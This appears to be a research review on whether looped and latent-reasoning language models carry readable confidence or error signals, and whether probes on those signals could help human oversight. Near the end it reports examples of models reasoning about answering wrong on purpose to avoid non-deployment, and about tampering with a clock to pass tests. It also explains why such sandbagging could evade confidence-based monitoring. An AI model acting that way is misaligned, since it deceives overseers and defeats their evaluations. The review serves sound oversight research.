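A gate like Ouro's estimates whether more computation is helping, not whether the answer is right. If a model settles on a wrong answer, a convergence rule will stop it, and a confidence rule may too.

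Pagadala tested the probe on Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations that it wasn't trained on. The probe stopped the model at the second loop for 1,785 of the 1,930 questions, each time estimating at least a 96% chance that the answer wouldn't change. But only 40% of the model's answers were correct. Running all four loops would have raised this to just 43%, so stopping too soon didn't cause most of the errors.

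The probe's predictions were also wrong too often, since its early stops lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, far more than the one-point limit. Ouro's gate stayed within the limit by hardly ever stopping early. Le and colleagues list how stopping rules behave on unfamiliar kinds of problems as an open question.

Even on familiar benchmarks, the signals only modestly predicted whether the answer would stay the same. On practice data, the AUROC was 0.69 for the probe and 0.60 for Ouro's gate.

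Confidence is closer to what an overseer wants because it is at least an estimate of the chance of being right. But that estimate can become less accurate as a model keeps thinking. When Olszowiec and colleagues had Ouro's reasoning versions predict each next word of a prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 13–14 percentage points at the first loop to 18–21 at the last.

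Confidence and convergence rules also behave differently on a problem the model can't solve. A confidence rule keeps the model looping until it reaches the limit, while a convergence rule stops it once its answer settles, even if it is still unsure. An overseer who recorded both signals could tell whether the model stopped because it was confident or because its answer had stopped changing while it was still unsure.

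## Do latent states reveal whether the reasoning is going wrong?

Latent states reveal to some extent whether the reasoning is going wrong. In two looped models, classifiers that read the hidden states predict better than chance whether an answer will be right, in one case before the model has stated it. But much of their predictive accuracy may come from recognising hard questions, and much of the remaining signal is also present in the text the model writes. Nobody appears to have shown that a latent-reasoning model uses this information itself.

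### Right and wrong trajectories in Huginn

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn, which starts its loops from random noise and can therefore reach different answers to the same problem. They tested it on three sets of school mathematics problems, one set of common-sense questions and one set of short Python programs.

An answer's trajectory is the series of hidden states that led to it. Among 100 trajectories sampled for one problem, those that led to right answers tended to be closer together than those that led to wrong answers. The two groups were similar in the first few loops and differed more in later ones.

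Du and colleagues gave Huginn one-digit arithmetic problems and decoded its hidden states into a ranking of likely digits. For (3 × 2) + 1, it ranked 6 first after 32 and 48 loops, then switched to the right answer, 7, by loop 64. For (8 − 2) + 2, it ranked 6 first after 32 loops and still did after 64, with the right answer, 8, in third place. It seems to have done the subtraction but not finished the addition.

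They then trained a small transformer to predict from a trajectory whether the answer was right. To use its predictions, they sampled 20 trajectories per problem, drew one at random, and accepted it with probability

e^((r − r_max) / β)

r is the classifier's score for that trajectory, r_max is the highest score among the 20, and β sets how strict the selection is. If β is 0.01, a trajectory that scores 0.01 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance. They kept drawing until they accepted one. The formula keeps some randomness because always taking the top-scoring trajectory would also exploit the classifier's mistakes.

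| Dataset | Classifier's AUROC | Correct without selection | Correct when selected by Huginn's confidence | Correct when selected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.884 | 32.6% | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (mathematics) | – | 26.5% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.987 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.671 | 50.0% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.807 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

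On SVAMP, the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, yet selecting with it gains only 2.1 points, because Huginn rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Of the 1,000 test problems, it got 454 wrong on all 20 tries and 486 right on all 20, which left only 60 where selection could help. A classifier based only on which of these three groups each problem belonged to would have an AUROC of at least 0.998, without any information about individual attempts.

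### Recognising hard questions

The main rival explanation for any probe that predicts errors is that it detects how hard the question is. Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a probe could predict many errors without detecting whether the reasoning is going wrong.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this affects the AUROC, which compares every right answer with every wrong one. Some of those pairs are two answers to the same question, and the rest are answers to different questions. If λ is the share of pairs from the same question, then

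overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Suppose a model tries an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then tries a hard one ten times and gets it right once. A probe gives every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe scores the right answer higher in 81, the same in 18 and lower in one, so its AUROC is 0.90. The 18 ties are the pairs from the same question, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

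Comparing answers to the same question therefore controls for difficulty. Studies that collect only one answer per question can't do this, because λ is then zero. They can only check whether the probe beats a baseline that is given the question.

Published probes on models that reason in text have AUROCs of roughly 0.79 to 0.95, but a predictor can score in that range without reading any of the reasoning. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers was right using only the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, and reached an AUROC of 0.873.

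Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning, using a smaller DeepSeek model and 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Its overall AUROC was 0.849, close to the published figure, but only 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough of both outcomes. A second probe, trained to compare attempts at the same problem, did little better, peaking at 0.556 after 32 tokens.

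By this standard, the Huginn classifier's AUROCs are weak evidence that it tracks the reasoning. The gains from selection are better evidence, because selection chooses among answers to the same problem, and knowing that the problem is hard doesn't help with that choice. On SVAMP, the classifier gained 2.1 of the 2.9 points available to a perfect selector, which would have reached 54.6%.

It is less clear what the classifier detected. Its input was hidden states averaged over the whole output, including the finished answer, so it may have been detecting wrong answers rather than problems in the reasoning that led to them. Du and colleagues also didn't compare it with a classifier given only the text.

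### Reading Ouro before it answers

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to rule out these explanations using Ouro-RLTT, a version of the larger Ouro model with extra reinforcement learning that rewards the path its hidden states take across the four loops.

The main task was a set of synthetic logic questions. For example, if it is not raining, and it is raining whenever the valve is not closed, is the valve closed? The model writes out some reasoning and then answers true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a linear probe on hidden states from three layers across all four loops.

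Earlier versions of the study stopped reading at the "final answer" line and described the result as "strictly pre-answer". A later audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could simply have been checking it. The latest version, from November 2026, withdraws the description and corrects several other errors:

- Variants of the same item had ended up in both the training and test data. Kirin now keeps all the answers to a question on one side.
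- A probe that compared two answers had learned to prefer the first, and the test always put the better answer first. The new probe gives the same verdict in either order.
- On GSM8K, the cut-off point depended on where the correct number first appeared, so it gave away information about the label. In a rerun, the original procedure also marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong although they were right, many of them because of a tight length limit.
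- When the probe combined hidden states with simple features such as the model's confidence, the simple features had almost no weight. This made it hard to tell whether the hidden states added anything.

For the new test, Kirin set the cut-off at 48 tokens without looking at which answers were right. This was the longest opening stretch in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. A detector with fixed rules then removed answers that had already stated one.

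On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written so far gave only 0.515. But the length of the question and the number of steps in its proof reached 0.686 with no information about the model's reasoning.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more questions with deeper proofs and fixed the analysis in advance. The table gives AUROCs on test questions from both sets. A dash marks a combination outside the main comparison. DeBERTa is a language model that Kirin trained to predict correctness from the question and the same 48 tokens.

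| Predictor | First set, all answers | Second set, all answers | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token confidence and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa, reading only the text | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.72 |
| Probe, token confidence and question features | – | 0.734 | 0.69 |

Across different questions, confidence and question features did as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to them raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software happened to divide the training questions, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 alternative divisions.

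Kirin included the correct option among the question features because the hidden states contained it, though an overseer wouldn't know which option was correct. In 155 attempts from the first set that ended in a wrong answer, a probe trained to predict the model's eventual answer picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice 17% of the time. Most of the probe's training examples ended correctly, so it may have learned to recognise the right answer rather than the model's choice. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was ignoring a solution it had already found.

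### Two answers to the same question

The stronger evidence comes from comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%.

The probe seems mostly to detect that the model is about to answer too soon. In a check made after the main result, Kirin found that the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe picked the right answer 76% of the time in those pairs and 52% of the time, about chance, in the rest.

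Bulut found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek model. Nearly all the information about individual attempts came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the model had hardly reasoned at all in the failed attempts, which were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. Detecting such hasty answers is useful, but a model that reasons at length from a false assumption may show no sign of haste.

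An overseer may not need the hidden states to detect haste in Ouro. DeBERTa did about as well as the probe from the text alone, both across questions and within them. On the first set, DeBERTa's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each attempt by its first answer instead of its last, while the probe stayed near 0.78. But the second set also used first-answer labels, and DeBERTa matched the probe there. Even a much simpler classifier based on words and word fragments chose the right answer in 75% of the same pairs.

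This comparison is possible because Ouro writes out its reasoning. A model like Coconut might leave no text for a second reader, which would make its hidden states more valuable, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would contain the same signal.

The result has also not been replicated elsewhere so far. On GSM8K, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version of the model without the extra reinforcement learning, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Kirin calls these tests unresolved because both intervals include chance as well as effects large enough to matter.

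### When the information appears

Researchers can read the same layer of a looped model after each loop. Kirin did this in a separate experiment, using a probe to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probe was right 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for guessing. In Huginn, the same kind of probe improved from 33% to 44% over eight loops.

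Ouro's first loop seems to contain the same signal as later loops, only weaker. In the new version of Kirin, probes trained on the last loop read the first loop about as well as probes trained on the first loop itself. A weaker signal is a simpler explanation than Kirin's original conclusion, which was that the first loop stored the information in a different form because probes trained there worked badly on later loops.

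Probes of the same kind also work on MiniCPM, an ordinary transformer without loops. Du and colleagues got similar AUROCs from Llama and Mistral models by treating their successive layers as if they were loops.

### What the signal was good for

Kirin tested seven uses for the probes. They most clearly helped in deciding which answers to trust. When the model could decline to answer 30% of the time, using a probe together with simple features to decide when to decline made the remaining answers 92.6% correct, compared with 88.4% using the simple features alone. This probe used the reasoning up to the final answer line, so it could have been checking conclusions already present in the reasoning, but that doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust a finished answer.

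The probe that stopped after 48 tokens was less useful. Once the model had finished all four answers, adding the probe to a baseline that used their agreement, length and confidence gave no measurable improvement. The probe did detect some errors that agreement missed. Among answers that matched all the others to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

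A probe also beat random choice at picking a right answer from four finished ones, but so did a rule based on simple features such as length. On one set of 39 questions, the probe picked a right answer 34 times and the rule did so 35 times. Most of those questions had at least one unusable answer, and avoiding it was usually enough to pick a right one.

The previous section left open whether extra loops go to the questions that need them. Ouro-RLTT solved 38% of 50 held-out questions with one loop and 84% with two. But neither a probe nor Ouro's own stopping gate was reliably better than chance at choosing which questions should get more loops.

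Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by adding directions associated with success to its hidden states. None of the seven ways of choosing these directions consistently raised the success rate. The most elaborate used reinforcement learning to find a helpful change. This raised the reward in training, but on 12 new tasks the model succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 46% after a random change of the same size. These tests were small, some of the changes were very slight, and the directions came from older probes, so a better method might still work.

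### Signs that need no probe

An overseer could instead watch for simple signs of trouble, such as a hidden state that never settles. Olszowiec and colleagues measured this in eight looped models. They counted a token as settled if its hidden state moved less than a quarter as far per loop at the end as at the start.

The results depended far more on the model than on the problem. Huginn and two similar models settled on at least 98% of tokens, the larger Ouro model on 93% to 96%, and the smaller Ouro model on only 10% to 19%. In every model, the share changed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark. These flat results within mathematics give little support to Du and colleagues' suggestion that Huginn adjusts its thinking to a problem's difficulty. They had based it on Huginn's hidden states converging faster on school mathematics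 than on programming.

Olszowiec and colleagues did not test whether settling predicts right answers, but it can't be a very good guide in Huginn, because the model settles almost every time and still gets two thirds of GSM8K problems wrong.

They also added random noise to the starting state, the numbers from which the loops begin, without changing the wording of the prompt. Huginn and the two similar models receive the prompt again on every loop, and their rates of refusal and broken text hardly changed even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. Ouro receives the prompt only once, as the starting state itself, so the noise damages its only copy.

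When the noise was twice the size of the state, the smaller Ouro model refused 25% of unsafe requests, down from 73%. Among 73 cases where the noise removed a refusal, the model followed the harmful request in only 12. In 24 others it answered a harmless misreading of the request, and in 25 it began reasoning but never answered. When the noise was four times the size of the state, the models lost the prompt altogether. Some wrote broken text, but others wrote fluently about unrelated topics, and the reasoning versions confidently worked through problems that were not in the prompt. Fluent text therefore does not guarantee that the hidden states still contain the question.

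### Does the model use the signal?

All this evidence concerns readable signals, and Kirin states that nothing in the study shows that the model itself uses the information.

The failure to raise Ouro's success rate doesn't show that the model makes no use of a signal that its reasoning is going well. In Koizumi and colleagues' experiment, extra confidence made students more inclined to respond but no better at the task. If a model does use such a signal, strengthening it artificially might make the model stop sooner or hedge less, without making it right more often. A test of whether the model uses the signal would have to measure those behaviours.

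In experiments on ordinary models, changing an internal signal has sometimes changed the model's behavior and sometimes not. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), researchers changed a reasoning model's hidden states along the direction their probe used to read difficulty. This changed the probe's reading but not the length of the reasoning. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that changing a confidence signal in Google's Gemma 3 changed how often it declined to answer.

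Causal tests on latent-reasoning models have so far covered the reasoning but not any monitoring of it. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that transplanting the latent steps from one problem into another shifts the model towards the first problem's answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the latent steps from small models. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, on a task that involved following links through a graph.

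Yet earlier researchers had found the most striking pattern in Coconut's hidden states on the graph task, where the states seemed to represent several possible routes at once and gradually give more weight to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model trained on the same schedule but with fixed tokens in place of the latent steps. So an easy-to-read pattern that looks like reasoning can appear in a model that gets the same answers without latent steps.

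No published experiment appears to have changed a confidence or error signal in a latent-reasoning model and then measured whether the model loops for longer, backtracks or declines to answer. Kirin suspects that nothing in Ouro's training links the directions in which researchers can push its hidden states to the outcomes a probe predicts, and that developers would have to train such a link.

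## Do language models use and report their own confidence?

Language models use internal confidence signals to decide whether to answer a question, at least in simple tests. They can also report some of their internal states, but not reliably. A probe on their hidden states usually predicts whether they are right better than their stated confidence does.

This evidence comes mostly from ordinary transformers, which do their long reasoning in text, because few such tests exist for latent reasoners. In the closest one, researchers planted a concept in looped models' hidden states and tested whether the models could name it. No published study appears to have tested whether a latent-reasoning model's stated confidence follows an internal signal. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) describes a way to estimate confidence in latent reasoning, but only from outside, by adding noise to the latent steps and comparing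 the resulting answers.

### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

The clearest evidence that language models use their own confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

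OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which ones it declined than question difficulty, which was measured by how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs. Declining raised accuracy only a little, from 64% when the model had to answer everything to 69% on the questions it chose to answer.

To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers edited the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its hidden states over 25 questions on which it was confident and subtracted the average over 25 on which it was less confident, using only questions it had answered correctly. They then added this difference to the model's hidden states, or subtracted it from them, while the model processed 500 new questions.

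With no push in either direction, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% under the low-confidence push and 54% under the high-confidence push. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions. Koizumi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in students.

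Part of this effect arises because the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. A direction based on that gap will partly represent the inclination to decline. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on its confidence, but the confidence measure in that analysis also included the probability of declining.

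In another test, the researchers told models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and less often on questions where its earlier confidence had been high. But it didn't apply the threshold literally, since when it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the most effective one.

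Gemma's decisions didn't seem to draw on any hidden knowledge of the right answer. A probe on its hidden states just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its answer probabilities.

### What stated confidence tracks

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what models' confidence ratings reflect. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was given its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know".

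Four models answered without written reasoning and rated their confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings predicted whether the answer was right with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities of the answer tokens. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would later send the answer than whether it was right, with AUROCs typically 0.13 higher. For the token probabilities, the two AUROCs typically differed by only 0.02.

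This could happen even if the ratings were genuine but noisy estimates of correctness. If a model sends every answer rated above some cut-off, its ratings will match its decisions better than they match correctness. Kumaran therefore removed everything the ratings had in common with the token probabilities. The remaining part of the ratings still predicted the decision, but predicted correctness at close to chance. In four models that reasoned in text first, stated confidence also predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness. An overseer who sees a stated confidence of 90% may therefore learn more about what the model will do than about whether it is right.

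Models also differ in whether they act on their confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models after each answer to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether or not they were right. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all were correct.

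Cacioli interprets a model's keeping all its answers as monitoring without control, but such a model may not be monitoring anything. The categories are also rough, since moving their boundaries by five points reclassified about half the models. There is clearer evidence that a model can judge its answers well afterwards yet rarely seek help beforehand. Sonnet was the best at withdrawing its mistakes, but when it could ask for a hint in exchange for half the credit, it answered 98.6% of the questions directly.

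### Can a model label its own hidden states?

Neurofeedback offers a broader test of what a model can report. In human neurofeedback, people watch a signal calculated from their brain activity and try to raise or lower it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for Llama and Qwen models.

The researchers chose a direction in a model's hidden states and ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through the model. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0, depending on where its average hidden state lay along that direction. The model then saw up to 256 labelled sentences and had to label a new one. In another task, it had to write a sentence that would get a particular label.

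The models improved with more examples. They labelled best along the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and their control was also strongest there. Among the other directions, most of which had no clear meaning, they labelled better along those where the hidden states varied most. But their labelling fell well short of the theoretical limit, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of what their hidden states contain. A latent-reasoning model's error signal might fall outside that part, especially if it doesn't correspond to any familiar concept.

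The labels in this experiment depended only on the sentences, so a model could learn them from the text, for instance by associating kind acts with the label 1, without monitoring its hidden states. A stricter test would change the hidden states while keeping the text the same.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues did this with factual questions in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the questions came with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly the hidden states represented each possible answer, they had the model turn those states into text and counted how often the answer appeared. After 30 labelled examples, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 had to classify an answer's strength as low, medium or high.

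The models predicted the correct level 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the three levels were not equally common, and in the most uneven case, always choosing the most common level would have been right about 56% of the time. On a score that gives the levels equal weight, the models got 0.40 to 0.46, while always choosing the most common level would have got 0.17 to 0.24. Each model also predicted its own levels better than it predicted the other model's.

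Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then added a hidden state representing the false answer without changing the text. Gemma's reports of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, and its reports of "low" fell from 54% to 20%. Adding an unrelated belief made little difference, so the reports depend on the internal state. But the added state might have acted like another mention of New York in the prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a separate monitoring process.

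### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when a pattern is added to their hidden states. To find the pattern for a word such as "ocean", Lindsey recorded the hidden states for the prompt "Tell me about ocean" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

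To succeed, the model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In one miss, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so a "yes" was good evidence of one.

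These results depended on explaining the experiment to the model first. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection seemed to reflect the concept.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a replication with 821 concepts in Qwen and Llama models. The models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one, and apples were a common wrong guess. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

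The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how well a model reports on its internal state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B denied injections in its output even when its internal layers showed signs of detecting them. Giving it a document about introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. But similar information lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

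Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Latent Introspection* cites a related result in which removing the directions associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model to detect brief injections. The model reached 85% accuracy with no false alarms, and the skill extended to concepts it had not seen in training. These results support the view that a model may need training to report states that already affect it.

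*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that when a model is asked a yes-or-no question about an injection, the injection might simply make it more likely to say yes. Lindsey had tested for this bias by asking unrelated questions that Opus normally answers with "no", and injections didn't produce more "yes" answers. The detections could still come from a simpler process, such as registering that something doesn't fit the context. That process might not help a model notice a mistake in its own reasoning, since the mistake would arise naturally and might fit the context.

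Another way to test introspection is to ask whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

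### Concept injection in looped models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried concept injection on Ouro and Huginn. For each word, they calculated the direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to output that word later. They then injected directions for concepts the model wasn't processing and checked how highly the model ranked those words in its report.

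In Ouro, the injected concept became the top-ranked word 31% of the time, but none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 in Huginn. An ordinary Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Ouro, also failed.

Huginn could report concepts that it was already processing. When Wang and Reid replaced a concept it was about to output with another, the new one was among its top five words 98% of the time. They connect Ouro's success to its training, which grades a prediction after every loop, while Huginn's training grades only the final output. Grading every loop might therefore make latent reasoning easier to report, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training caused the difference.

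The result also provides little evidence about confidence. Injecting a word may only make the model more likely to output it, without the model detecting the injection.

### Probes against stated confidence

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measured how much information models leave out when they state their confidence. Five open models estimated their chance of being right before and after answering questions on factual recall, mathematics and logic. Kale trained linear probes on the models' hidden states at the same two points.

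The probes did better than stated confidence in all three subjects, and the table shows by how much. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Subject | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering | Calibration error, before answering | Calibration error, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
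| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

Not all of this gap is information that the models had and failed to report. Unlike the models, the probes learned from about 1,000 marked answers to similar questions. A probe can reduce calibration error just by learning how often a model is right on that kind of question. It can also raise its AUROC by recognising hard questions, as Bulut showed for other probes. Related predictors that Kale trained on one subject did much worse on another, so they probably learned some subject-specific cues.

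Kale also trained predictors to estimate the score that a probe would give after the answer, using only the hidden states before it. On logic questions, these predictors reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary early probe and 0.72 for the later probe. The gains over the early probe were smaller on factual recall (0.70 to 0.73) and mathematics (0.63 to 0.65).

Developers can try to narrow the gap by training models to report their confidence more accurately. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes reasoning models that overstated their confidence, while a probe at the end of their chain of thought was much better calibrated. The researchers replaced the stated confidence in sample answers with the probe's scores, then trained a model on those answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), an analysis of hidden states suggests that calibration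 training works mainly by improving how a model puts an existing signal into words.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

To examine what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics not in the training set.

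Before training, the confidence the models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this was for confidence measured by the probe, so the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the models had learned to recognise what they knew or were relying on a simpler signal. They defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option, and consistency as how concentrated its probabilities were:

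consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Questions that a model confidently gets wrong therefore show whether it has learned to predict its consistency or its accuracy.

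On medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions that it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that. First-order confidence, which uses only the evidence behind the decision, has the same limit.

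On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the same model's predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency). When Yax and colleagues gave science or medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training.

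Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition because the model draws on a property of its own answer distribution. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition because the model learns which kinds of questions it gets right, as an outside observer could. Consistency tracking developed early in training and applied to new subjects, while accuracy tracking developed later and applied mainly to questions similar to those in training. Consistency tracking also worked with the probe halfway up the network, so it was not just copying the final output.

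Training a model to predict its accuracy may therefore not help an overseer detect confident errors on unfamiliar problems. The study covered small models that answered from memory, and reasoning might reveal errors that recall doesn't. The training also altered the networks so much that they could no longer answer questions. The results therefore describe the predictions of a modified copy rather than a working model's reports about itself.

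### How closely this resembles human self-monitoring

Qwen-32B's denials resemble blindsight, in which patients identify things they say they can't see. In both cases, information affects the system but is missing from its report. But the patients have brain damage, whereas a document in the prompt was enough to change Qwen's reports.

Models that detect that a concept has been injected but name the wrong one resemble the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who attributed their choices to factors that had not influenced them. But those people's explanations were plausible, whereas the models' wrong answer "apple" seems to be a default guess.

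Lindsey ran an experiment that parallels those on choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier hidden states, it accepted the word as intended. In the human experiments, people defended choosing faces they had rejected, even though no one had interfered with their memory in this way. The model therefore seems to have checked its earlier states, which many of those people did not do.

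Yax and colleagues cite similar evidence from humans, a 2021 study in which Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian found that people's confidence in visual judgments reflected self-consistency more closely than accuracy. But that study measured how likely people were to repeat an answer, not how concentrated their beliefs were at one moment.

Another difference is that researchers often ask a model for its confidence in a separate step, after showing it the question and its own answer. The model may then judge the answer much as it would someone else's, without using anything from the computation that produced it. A model that reasons in hidden states would leave less text to check in this way.

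## Could such signals replace readable reasoning for overseers?

Metacognitive signals probably could not replace readable reasoning. A confidence or error signal shows only how well the work is going by the model's own standard, while a written chain of thought can show what the model plans to do and why. Such signals could still help overseers choose which episodes to inspect, but overseers would then need a readable account of the model's reasoning in those episodes. Probes and tools that translate hidden states into text can provide part of that account, though not yet reliably.

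### A plan, and how well it is going

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives examples of what overseers can learn from written reasoning. In one test, OpenAI's researchers told a model that they would not deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The model reasoned about giving a wrong answer on purpose and wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another, a model given an impossible coding task considered tampering with the clock to pass the tests and noted that this was "arguably cheating". In both examples the text reveals the action and its purpose, and in the second it also shows that the model recognized the action might be cheating.

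If a model reasoned in hidden states and deliberately gave a wrong answer, overseers who could read only its confidence might not notice, even if they could read it perfectly. The model knows the right answer and how to avoid giving it, so its confidence would look much like that of a model that has correctly completed an ordinary task. An honest model struggling with a hard problem would seem less confident than either. For the same reason, probes trained to predict honest mistakes could miss deliberate ones.

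Bad behaviour may involve internal conflict. A model that deceives someone has to keep track of both what is true and what it is saying, and training may have given it competing tendencies, such as to be honest and to seek a good score. If this conflict shows up in the model's hidden states, overseers could use it to choose which episodes to inspect.

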